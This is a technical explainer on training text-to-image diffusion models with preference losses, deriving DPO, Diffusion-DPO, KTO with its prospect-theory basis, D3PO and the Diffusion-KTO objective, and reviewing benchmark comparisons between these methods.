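# Training image diffusion models on likes and dislikes with Kahneman-Tversky and other binary-label losses

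## Diffusion models, preference pairs and single verdicts

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Developers first train such a model on a very large collection of captioned images, mostly from the web, and many then fine-tune it to produce pictures people like more. The common fine-tuning methods use pairs of images for the same prompt, along with a person's choice between the two. A smaller family of methods uses single images, each marked liked or disliked. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) introduced the main example, Diffusion-KTO, which adapts Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a loss for language models.

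The case for training on single likes and dislikes is that they are plentiful. People leave them on images all over the internet, whereas collecting preference pairs usually requires annotators to rank images. But pairwise methods also need the second image for a mathematical reason, so a method that drops it has to find a replacement.

### Training and sampling

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the training recipe on which this work builds. Take an image $x_0$ from the data, pick a step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$ (they used $T = 1000$), draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and mix the two:

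$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so $x_1$ is almost the clean image and $x_T$ is almost pure noise. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, receives $x_t$, the step number and, in a text-to-image model, the prompt $c$. Its output is an estimate of the noise. Training lowers the denoising error, the squared difference between the noise that went in and the estimate:

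$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

A bound on the probability of the data gives each step its own weight in this average, but Ho and colleagues dropped the weights because the pictures improved. On the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10, dropping them lowered FID, a distance between generated and real images where lower is better, from 13.51 to 3.17, although the fit measured as probability got slightly worse. The denoising error is therefore a loose stand-in for the log-probability of an image.

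Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current $x_t$, and the sampler subtracts a scaled version of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise to get $x_{t-1}$. Each step is a draw from a Gaussian whose centre depends on the network's estimate and whose width Ho and colleagues fixed in advance. The log-probability of a step is therefore a negative squared distance, up to constants, so comparing two models on the same step means comparing their squared errors.

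Stable Diffusion v1-5, the model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned, does all this in a compressed space. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder that shrinks an image to a smaller array of numbers, ran the noising and denoising on that array, and fed in the prompt through cross-attention layers. The loss has the same form, but the compressed array replaces the image.

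The simplest way to fine-tune a diffusion model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which here means ordinary denoising training on only the liked images. Li and colleagues use it as a baseline, as do Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*. SFT ignores the disliked images, and nothing in its loss keeps the model near its starting point.

### Reward and distance from the reference model

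Preference methods start from a different objective. Suppose a function $r(c,x)$ gives the reward of image $x$ for prompt $c$, a number that is higher the more people like the image. Write $\pi(x|c)$ for the probability that the model in training generates $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x|c)$ for the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before fine-tuning. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{c,\;x\sim\pi(\cdot|c)}\big[r(c,x)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot|c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|c)\big]$$

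The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x|c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x|c)}\right]$$

To compute the KL divergence, we draw images from the trained model, divide each image's probability under that model by its probability under the reference model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. The factor $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a paper on language models, gives two reasons for this penalty: a learned reward is accurate only near the outputs it was fitted on, and without the penalty a model can collapse onto a handful of high-reward answers.

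This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, maximising it is the same as minimising the average under $\pi$ of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define

$$\pi^*(x|c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x|c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(c,x)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(c)=\sum_x \pi_{\text{ref}}(x|c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(c,x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition the quantity to minimise becomes $D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*] - \log Z(c)$. Only the first part depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero at $\pi = \pi^*$. The best model is thus the reference model with every image's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

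$$r(c,x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x|c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x|c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

The log-ratio on the right is the implicit reward (some papers include the factor $\beta$, others leave it out). Evaluating the two models gives the reward up to the constant $\beta\log Z(c)$, without a separate reward model. That constant can't be computed in practice because $Z(c)$ is a sum over every image the reference model could produce for the prompt.

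*Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes $\beta\log Z(c)$ as a baseline. The best model makes an image more probable than the reference model does exactly when the image's reward exceeds the baseline for its prompt. Suppose the reference model produces only two images for each prompt, equally often, and $\beta$ is 1. If the rewards are 1 and 0, the baseline is 0.62 and the log-ratios are +0.38 and −0.62. If the rewards on another prompt are 3 and 2, the baseline is 2.62 and the log-ratios are the same. An image with reward 2 therefore becomes less probable on the second prompt, even though an image with reward 1 becomes more probable on the first. Rafailov and colleagues prove in general that two reward functions have the same best model if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

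### The constant cancels in a pair

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) combines this result with the Bradley-Terry model of choice, under which the probability that a person prefers image $x^w$ to image $x^l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Both images belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(c)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains uses only the two models' probabilities. Fitting it to recorded choices by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss. With $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $h_\theta(c,x)$ for its log-ratio, $\log\big(\pi_\theta(x|c)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x|c)\big)$, the loss is

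$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(c,x^w) - h_\theta(c,x^l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The gradient of the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate without this weighting.

A language model can compute $\log\pi_\theta$ word by word. For a diffusion model the probability of a finished image is a sum over every path of noisy intermediates that could have led to it, which nobody can evaluate. Bram Wallace and colleagues worked around this in Diffusion-DPO. As Kang and colleagues set out the derivation, the method first replaces the probability of the image by the probability of a whole denoising path. It then moves an average outside the logarithm by Jensen's inequality, which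 gives a bound on the loss in place of the loss itself. Finally it takes the noisy intermediates from the forward process, where noise goes onto the known image, because sampling them from the model would be too slow. After these steps each log-ratio has turned into a drop in denoising error, as *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) also explains. For a single step $t$, define

$$r_t(x_0) = \|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$$

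This is positive when the trained model predicts the noise better than the reference model does. The Diffusion-DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,T\,\lambda(t)\,\big(r_t(x_0^w)-r_t(x_0^l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

with the average running over pairs, steps and noise. One training example needs four denoising errors: the trained model and the reference model, each on the preferred and on the rejected image. The weight $\lambda(t)$ is usually a constant, and papers differ in how much of the factor in front they fold into $\beta$; *ColorFLUX* (2026), for instance, writes it simply as $\beta/2$. Values of $\beta$ for diffusion models look enormous next to those for language models. Kang and colleagues use 5,000, against a default of 0.1 in the original DPO code. Differences in denoising error are tiny, though. Suppose training lowers the error on the preferred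 image from 0.2000 to 0.1998 and raises it on the rejected one from 0.2000 to 0.2001. The margin is 0.0003, and with 2,500 in front of it the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.39.

The loss depends only on the margin, so a model could lower the loss while getting worse at denoising both images, as long as it got worse faster on the rejected one.

The per-step quantity $r_t$ may not track preference well in practice. Kang and colleagues tested it on 5,000 random pairs of images with known human choices. It was higher for the preferred image in 48.3 per cent of pairs for the published Diffusion-DPO model, and in 50.7 per cent for both the published Diffusion-KTO model and SFT, all close to chance. The same models do well when automatic scorers rate their images. So training on an implicit reward can improve the images without producing a usable measure of preference, and the derivation above is better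 read as the motivation for a loss than as a description of what the trained network has learned. Kang and colleagues also found that the size of $r_t$ varies considerably between steps and is smaller in the early, noisy part of generation.

### One image per prompt

Now suppose a prompt has one image and one verdict. The image's implicit reward can still be approximated in the same way, but it equals the true reward minus $\beta\log Z(c)$, and without a second image this constant does not cancel. In the toy case above, a person who likes any image with a reward above 1.5 would like both images on the second prompt. But the best model raises the probability of one image and lowers that of the other, so a "like" alone does not determine whether the log-ratio should rise or fall.

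Every loss for single verdicts must therefore replace the missing constant with something else. KTO and Diffusion-KTO use a reference point estimated from other examples in the batch, and Bai and colleagues' Threshold-Guided Optimization (TGO) uses one cut-off for the whole dataset. Neither is the prompt-specific number that the theory requires.

A dislike marks an image as bad whatever the alternatives were, while a choice between two images records which was better but not whether either was good. Data of roughly this single-verdict kind existed before Diffusion-KTO. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) mentions about 30,000 good-or-bad labels that Lee and colleagues gathered from crowd workers, and almost 200,000 ratings of single images in the Simulacra Aesthetic Captions dataset.

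### Pick-a-Pic v2

Most of the experiments still use pairs. The dataset of Kirstain and colleagues comes from a web application in which people typed their own prompts. The application showed two images, and the user picked one or declared a tie. It then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the comparisons continued until the user changed the prompt. Since the winner stayed on screen, the same image could win one comparison and lose the next. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL. The users were volunteers with an interest in the result, recruited through social media.

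The first version of Pick-a-Pic held 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. Kang and colleagues count about 900,000 training pairs over some 58,000 prompts in the second, Pick-a-Pic v2. A typical record has a prompt, a preferred image and a rejected image. The dataset doesn't label individual images as liked or disliked, so Li and colleagues had to derive those labels from the comparisons. It also includes user identifiers, which let researchers collect one person's choices into a history, as *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does with the first version.

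### The automatic scorers

Human judges are slow and expensive, so most published comparisons use models to score images instead, and five of these scorers appear repeatedly. The comparisons usually report a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a scorer gives one diffusion model's image a higher score than another's.

| Scorer | What it estimates | Uses the prompt | Human preference data behind it |
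|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Which image a user would prefer | Yes | Pick-a-Pic, first version |
| HPS v2 | Which image a person would prefer | Yes | Human Preference Dataset v2 |
| ImageReward | Human preference | Yes | 136,892 comparisons by crowd workers |
| CLIP | Match between image and text | Yes | None |
| LAION aesthetics classifier | The rating a person would give for looks | No | Aesthetic ratings |

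*Human Preference Score v2* (2023) says the HPS v2 dataset covers images from nine generators and photographs from the COCO collection. *HPSv3* (2025) reports that that dataset contains 798,000 choices over 434,000 images. The crowd workers who judged images for ImageReward followed written criteria, and other people had written the prompts.

PickScore results need the most careful interpretation. PickScore was trained on choices from the same pool of users that supplies the training images for Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO, so a high PickScore win rate partly measures how well a model has learned those users' preferences. HPS v2 and ImageReward were trained on other people's choices and provide a more independent check. The aesthetics classifier scores images without the prompt, so it can give a high score to an attractive image that doesn't match the prompt.

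Kirstain and colleagues tested several scorers on 500 held-out comparisons from their dataset. A scorer received half a point if its result or the user's choice, but not both, was a tie. PickScore reached 70.5 per cent, the first version of HPS 66.7, ImageReward 61.1 and CLIP 60.8. The aesthetics classifier scored 56.8, the same as random guessing. Human annotators, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, scored 68.0 per cent when predicting which image the original user had picked.

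## The Kahneman-Tversky loss in its original form

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979 and revised in 1992, describes how people choose between uncertain outcomes. For the 1992 version, they asked people what certain sum each of a series of monetary gambles was worth to them, and the answers differed from expected value in systematic ways. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) turned part of this theory into a loss for language models. The loss treats the implicit reward of a text as if it were money won or lost.

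### Prospect theory

According to prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, often what they already have. Each further dollar away from that point matters less than the one before (diminishing sensitivity), and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases (loss aversion). The 1992 value function combines these ideas. An outcome that lies a distance $d$ above or below the reference point has the value

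$$v_{\text{gain}}=d^{\alpha}\qquad\text{or}\qquad v_{\text{loss}}=-\lambda\,d^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets the curvature, and $\lambda$ is the extra weight on losses. The median estimates were $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$, though individuals varied.

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) uses the example of a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning \$100 and a 20 per cent chance of losing \$100, which pays \$60 on average. With a reference point of zero and the median parameters, the win has a value of $100^{0.88} = 57.5$ and the loss has a value of $-2.25 \times 57.5 = -129.5$. The weighted average is $0.8 \times 57.5 - 0.2 \times 129.5 = 20.1$, which is the value of a certain gain of $20.1^{1/0.88}$, or about \$30. So a person with these parameters would give up the gamble for about half of what it pays on average. If $\lambda$ were 1 instead of 2.25,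 the certain gain would be about \$56, so loss aversion accounts for most of the discount.

The full theory also distorts the probabilities, because people overweight extreme outcomes and underweight ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues give the example of a 60 per cent chance of \$50 and a 20 per cent chance of \$100. If the chance of winning \$100 feels like 30 per cent and the chance of winning at least \$50 still feels like 80 per cent, the \$100 prize gets a weight of 0.3 and the \$50 prize gets 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The calculation above and KTO both omit this distortion.

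### Building the loss

Let $y$ be a text that answers the prompt $c$, and let $h_\theta(c,y)$ be its log-ratio, defined as for images. KTO uses this log-ratio in place of the dollar amount. It is zero for every text before training starts.

The power curve made training numerically unstable, which Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute to the exponent. The slope of $d^{0.88}$ grows without limit as $d$ approaches zero, and every log-ratio starts at zero. They replaced the power curve with the logistic function $\sigma$, which has a similar S shape, steepest at the reference point and flatter for large gains and losses. A factor $\beta$ inside the function sets how quickly it flattens. In DPO, $\beta$ comes from the KL penalty. KTO introduces it separately as a degree of risk aversion, although in practice it affects how far the model drifts from the reference model much as it does in DPO.

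Next comes the reference point, $z_0$. In DPO, the rejected text can serve as the reference point for the preferred one. KTO has no second text, so it uses the average log-ratio over everything the trained model might write for the prompt, which is exactly the KL divergence:

$$z_0=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|c)}\big[h_\theta(c,y')\big]=D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot|c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|c)\big]$$

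In theory this choice also removes the constant $\beta\log Z(c)$ that a single example leaves behind. For the best model $\pi^*$, the log-ratio of every text equals its reward divided by $\beta$, minus $\log Z(c)$. The average log-ratio contains the same $\log Z(c)$, so subtracting it gives

$$\beta\,(h^*-z_0)=r(c,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*(\cdot|c)}\big[r(c,y')\big]$$

The result is the text's reward minus the average reward of the model's own output for that prompt. In the earlier toy case, where rewards of 1 and 0 gave log-ratios of +0.38 and −0.62, the reference point is 0.11, and subtracting it gives +0.27 and −0.73. Rewards of 3 and 2 give the same two values, so the loss still doesn't match a person who likes everything with a reward above 1.5 and would therefore like both texts. The cancellation also needs a separate reference point for each prompt, whereas KTO in practice uses one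 rough estimate for a whole batch.

Finally, KTO splits the loss-aversion coefficient $\lambda$ into two weights, $\lambda_D$ for liked texts and $\lambda_U$ for disliked ones (the letters stand for "desirable" and "undesirable"). The full loss is

$$L_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{c,y}\big[\lambda_y-v(c,y)\big],\qquad v(c,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_\theta(c,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is liked}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-h_\theta(c,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is disliked}\end{cases}$$

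Here $\lambda_y$ is the weight that matches the label, and it is there only to keep the loss from going negative. The loss is therefore $\lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(\beta(h_\theta-z_0))]$ for a liked text and $\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(h_\theta-z_0))$ for a disliked one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, both weights at 1, a log-ratio of 10 and a reference point of 2, the loss is 0.31 if the text is labeled "liked" and 0.69 if it is labeled "disliked".

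Ethayarajh and colleagues' intuition is that this works because the model has to learn what specifically makes a text good. Suppose the model raises the log-ratio of the liked text from 10 to 15 but also raises the log-ratios of its other texts by 5. The reference point then moves from 2 to 7, the difference is still 8, and the loss stays at 0.31. If the model instead raises only the liked text's log-ratio to 15 and the reference point stays at 2, the loss falls to 0.21.

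The gradient supports only a weaker version of that argument. To keep training stable, KTO treats $z_0$ as a constant when it computes an update, so the gradient pushes the probability of a liked text up whether or not the change is blunt. The reference point affects only the size of the push, because it determines where the text falls on the curve.

### Human-aware losses

The paper places KTO in a family of human-aware losses, or HALOs. A loss is a HALO if, apart from a constant, it can be computed by taking each example's implicit reward, subtracting the average implicit reward under some reference distribution, applying a function that never decreases, and averaging over the data with fixed weights. DPO is a HALO whose function is $\log\sigma$ and whose reference distribution contains only the rejected text. The clipped objective of PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers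 have long used to train language models on human feedback, is also a HALO.

The definition requires neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the name by analogy with hardware-aware algorithms and do not claim that such a loss fully captures human behaviour.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" compared two human-aware losses, DPO and a simplified PPO, with two methods outside that family. The human-aware losses did as well or better at every model size, but the gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Four methods are too few to isolate what the human-aware losses have in common. The PPO result was more useful. The simplified PPO used only rewards of +1 for preferred texts and −1 for rejected ones, yet it matched DPO on every model except the largest, which suggested that a binary label might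 be enough.

### What comes from psychology

| | Prospect theory, 1992 | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Money | Log-ratio of the two models |
| Reference point | Often what a person already has | KL divergence from the reference model |
| Curve | Power function, median exponent 0.88 | Logistic function, scaled by $\beta$ |
| Loss aversion | Median factor of 2.25 | $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, both 1 by default |
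| Distorted probabilities | Yes | No |

KTO keeps the reference point and the S-shaped curve. The logistic function is symmetric about its midpoint, so with equal weights a gain raises the value as much as an equal loss lowers it. The default KTO loss therefore has no loss aversion, even though loss aversion mostly explained the choice in the gamble.

Unequal weights don't quite restore loss aversion either. In prospect theory, $\lambda$ applies to any outcome below the reference point, while KTO's weights depend on the label. A liked text below the reference point is a loss under prospect theory, but KTO still gives it the liked-text weight $\lambda_D$. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the two schemes match only when training has moved every liked text above the reference point and every disliked text below it.

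KTO leaves out prospect theory's probability weights because people never see the full distribution of texts a model could produce. Liu and colleagues, two of whom worked on KTO, later argued that this amounts to assuming people perceive the probabilities of those texts accurately. They modified the loss to reintroduce a distortion by clipping the log-ratio of each word or word fragment, and they regularly updated the reference model. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on fresh samples from the model gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on a fixed dataset, and the modified losses closed that gap using the fixed data. But they had to assume that people distort the probabilities of texts in the same way as the probabilities of monetary prizes.

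The choice of value function has a similar weakness. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people perceive text quality, and they leave the search for a better one to future work. Prospect theory suggested the form of the loss, but only experiments can justify using it.

### The 2024 experiments

The main comparison covered seven models from two families, Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and Llama (7, 13 and 30 billion). The training data combined three public preference datasets. DPO trained on the pairs, while KTO trained on each pair as two separate examples, with the preferred text labelled liked and the rejected text disliked. GPT-4 then judged whether each model's answers were better than the texts that supervised fine-tuning would have used as targets.

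When both methods followed a round of SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size. Without SFT, KTO did better on all three Llama models, with significant differences at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. Answer length may explain part of the Llama result. DPO without SFT produced much longer answers that rambled and invented further turns of the conversation, and GPT-4 was told to consider conciseness when judging answers.

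A separate experiment compared KTO with DPO by fine-tuning Zephyr-β-SFT, a version of Mistral-7B, on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. KTO scored 53.5 per cent on the school mathematics test GSM8K, against 40.0 for DPO, and 52.6 against 44.1 on a set of hard reasoning tasks. It did worse than DPO on TydiQA, a question-answering test in several languages, scoring 31.2 against 36.5.

These experiments did not show whether KTO was still benefiting from the hidden pairs in its data, so Ethayarajh and colleagues ran two further tests. In one, they trained Mistral-7B on the OpenAssistant dataset and kept only one text per prompt, which removed 72 per cent of the data. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to the target texts 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 65.2 per cent for KTO on all the texts and 60.0 per cent for DPO. Each figure has a margin of nearly 4 points, so the results suggest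 that KTO kept up with DPO on far less data. The difference between KTO and DPO was larger with human judges, who made 214 comparisons for each model and chose KTO's answers 72.9 per cent of the time and DPO's 62.1 per cent, a significant difference.

The other test used Llama-7B and discarded up to 90 per cent of the liked texts while keeping all the disliked ones. KTO still outperformed DPO at the extreme of one liked text for every ten disliked, with $\lambda_D$ raised to 13.33 to compensate.

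In both tests, training did not use pairs, but the labels still came from pairwise comparisons. "Liked" and "disliked" meant only that a text had won or lost a comparison, a conversion that the paper describes as naive. Most of the image experiments use the same conversion, because Pick-a-Pic v2 also consists of comparisons.

### Contradictory preferences

Surprisingly, a loss that discards the pairing can match one that uses it. One explanation in the paper is that real preferences contradict one another, and Theorem 4.3 describes how the two losses respond to these contradictions.

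Take a prompt with exactly two possible answers, $a$ and $b$. A share $p$ of the recorded comparisons, more than half, favours $a$, and the rest favour $b$. The best model under the DPO loss satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(a|c)}{\pi^*(b|c)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b|c)}$$

Suppose 60 per cent favour $a$, the reference model produces $a$ only 20 per cent of the time, and $\beta$ is 1. The ratio is then $1.5 \times 0.25 = 0.375$. The trained model produces $a$ 27 per cent of the time and $b$, the minority's choice, 73 per cent of the time.

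KTO breaks the same comparisons into single labels, so $a$ is liked in 60 per cent of its examples and disliked in 40, and the shares for $b$ are reversed. Write $u_a$ and $u_b$ for $\beta(h_\theta-z_0)$ on the two answers. With both weights equal to 1, the loss adds up to

$$1-0.2\,\sigma(u_a)+0.2\,\sigma(u_b)$$

Training can lower this only by making $a$ more probable relative to $b$, whichever answer is more probable under the reference model. The proof assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the only possible answers, that $\lambda_D = \lambda_U$, and that the reference point stays fixed during each update.

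The theorem is weaker than it appears, because it compares the end point of DPO with the direction of a KTO update. DPO also moves towards the majority here, from 20 to 27 per cent, but stops because its loss balances the recorded preferences against the reference model. The KTO update has no such stopping point and keeps favouring $a$, even if the majority is only 51 per cent. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness.

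The result also depends on $\beta$. At the common setting of 0.1, a 60–40 split gives a factor of $1.5^{10}$, about 58, and the probability of $a$ under the best DPO model is 94 per cent. The minority's answer would then be more likely than $a$ under that model only if the reference model made it more than 58 times as likely as $a$, or if opinion were much more evenly split.

The paper adds that examples with extreme implicit rewards, many of which may be mislabelled, have little effect on KTO training. For these reasons, it recommends DPO when preferences are clean and consistent, and KTO when they are noisy or the feedback is binary to begin with.

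### Later comparisons

Later tests have not confirmed a general advantage for KTO. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a rival pairwise loss, tuned each baseline's settings and compared the baselines from four starting models. The table gives win rates in per cent against answers from GPT-4 models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for length.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: KTO | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | Arena-Hard: KTO | Arena-Hard: DPO |
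|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 13.1 | 15.1 | 5.6 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.5 | 26.8 | 17.9 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 14.2 | 18.2 | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 33.1 | 40.3 | 26.4 | 32.6 |

DPO is ahead in seven of the eight comparisons. The first row closely resembles the Zephyr experiment in the KTO paper, with the same base model, the same preference dataset and a similar round of SFT. Without the length correction, the AlpacaEval 2 win rates were 12.5 per cent for KTO and 7.8 per cent for DPO in the KTO paper, but 9.1 and 12.5 per cent in *SimPO*. Tuning is a plausible reason for the reversal, though the sampling and judging may also have differed.

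*AlphaDPO* (2024) found more mixed results, with KTO doing worse than DPO on all five measures for Llama-3-8B Instruct but better on four of the five for Mistral-7B Instruct.

Xiaoyi Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on preference pairs the models had generated from GSM8K problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, KTO averaged 50.5 per cent and DPO 49.8 over five runs, a difference well within the noise. Plain SFT on correct answers beat both, with 54.4 per cent. At 7 billion, KTO scored 80.2 and DPO 83.9, contrary to the 2024 finding that KTO's advantage appears in larger models. But Li used one learning rate for every method, while Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO usually needs a rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's.

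Labels for computer code are naturally binary, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO and KTO on the same pool of candidate programs, pairing a passing program with a failing one for DPO and labelling programs individually for KTO. Across seven scores, the two methods never differed by more than 1.2 percentage points, and KTO was slightly ahead on five.

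## Carrying the loss over to denoising steps

KTO needs the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model for every example. For a finished image, this runs into the same obstacle that Diffusion-DPO had to work around, the sum over all denoising paths:

$$\pi_\theta(x_0|c)=\int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\;dx_1\cdots dx_T$$

Training through even a single path takes a lot of memory. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) report in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* that each noisy image on the path took about 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, even when they trained only a small set of added weights. A path usually has 20 to 50 images, so one update would take more than 100 gigabytes. Their method, D3PO, breaks the path into single steps and trains on each step separately. Li and colleagues built Diffusion-KTO on the same idea.

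### Each step as an action

D3PO treats image generation as a series of decisions, in the reinforcement learning sense. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image $x_t$. The action is the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$, and the policy is the probability $\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)$ that the model produces it. Kevin Black and colleagues had earlier described denoising in almost the same way in DDPO, a method that trains on scores. *VGGRPO* (2026), a paper on video generation, explains that the advantage of this approach is that each Gaussian step has an exact log-probability.

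A reward for every step would require someone to judge half-finished pictures, and the early ones look like static. D3PO instead uses the action value $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well from then on. It takes the place of the reward in the familiar objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\big[Q^*(s,a)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s)\big]$$

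The argument that gave the implicit reward of a whole image now gives the value of a single step:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}$$

This relation lacks the constant that appeared in the whole-image version. In their proof, Yang and colleagues treat $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(Q^*/\beta)$ as a probability distribution, but it does not generally sum to one. Suppose the reference model has only two possible next steps, equally likely, with values of 1 and 3, and $\beta$ is 1. The two "probabilities" are then about 1.4 and 10.0. Dividing by their sum gives a valid distribution and puts a term $\beta\log Z(s)$ back into the relation, where $Z$ now depends on the noisy image as well as the prompt.

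D3PO partly avoids this problem. Both images in a pair start from the same noise, so the constant cancels at the first denoising step, but not at later steps, where the two paths differ. Diffusion-KTO has only one image, so the reference point again has to substitute for the constant.

D3PO also has to turn a judgment of the finished image into a judgment of each denoising step. It assumes that if people prefer one image, every step that produced it was better than the matching step of the other image. Yang and colleagues compare this with game-playing programs that give every move of a won game a reward of +1 and every move of a lost game −1. The assumption is crude, since a badly drawn hand may come from only a few steps, but it worked reasonably well in their tests. When the LAION aesthetics classifier chose the winner of each pair, D3PO did nearly as well as methods that trained on the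 classifier's actual scores.

In one experiment, they turned yes-or-no labels on single images into pairs, the reverse of what Li and colleagues did with Pick-a-Pic v2. To reduce deformed bodies in pictures of anime characters, they tagged the deformed images and assumed that every untagged image was better than any tagged one.

### From the value of a step to the loss

Li and colleagues start from the aim of making the average felt value of the model's denoising steps as high as possible:

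$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)}\Big[U\big(Q(s,a)-Q_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $U$ is the value function, for which their main version uses the logistic curve $\sigma$, and $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference point, which they estimate from unrelated examples in the batch. They then replace $Q$ with D3PO's log-ratio, and average over images $x_0$ from the dataset and over steps $t$ drawn at random:

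$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t}\left[U\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)}-Q_{\text{ref}}\right)\right]$$

On its own, this would raise the probability of every image in the dataset, including the disliked ones. The last change brings in the label, with $w=+1$ for a liked image and $w=-1$ for a disliked one. With $h_t$ for the log-ratio of the step in the formula above, the objective becomes

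$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t}\Big[U\big(w\,(\beta\,h_t-Q_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big]$$

This is the Diffusion-KTO objective. The two values of $w$ give the two cases of the original KTO loss, without the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$. Diffusion-KTO instead balances liked and disliked images through $\gamma$, the share of training draws that come from liked images.

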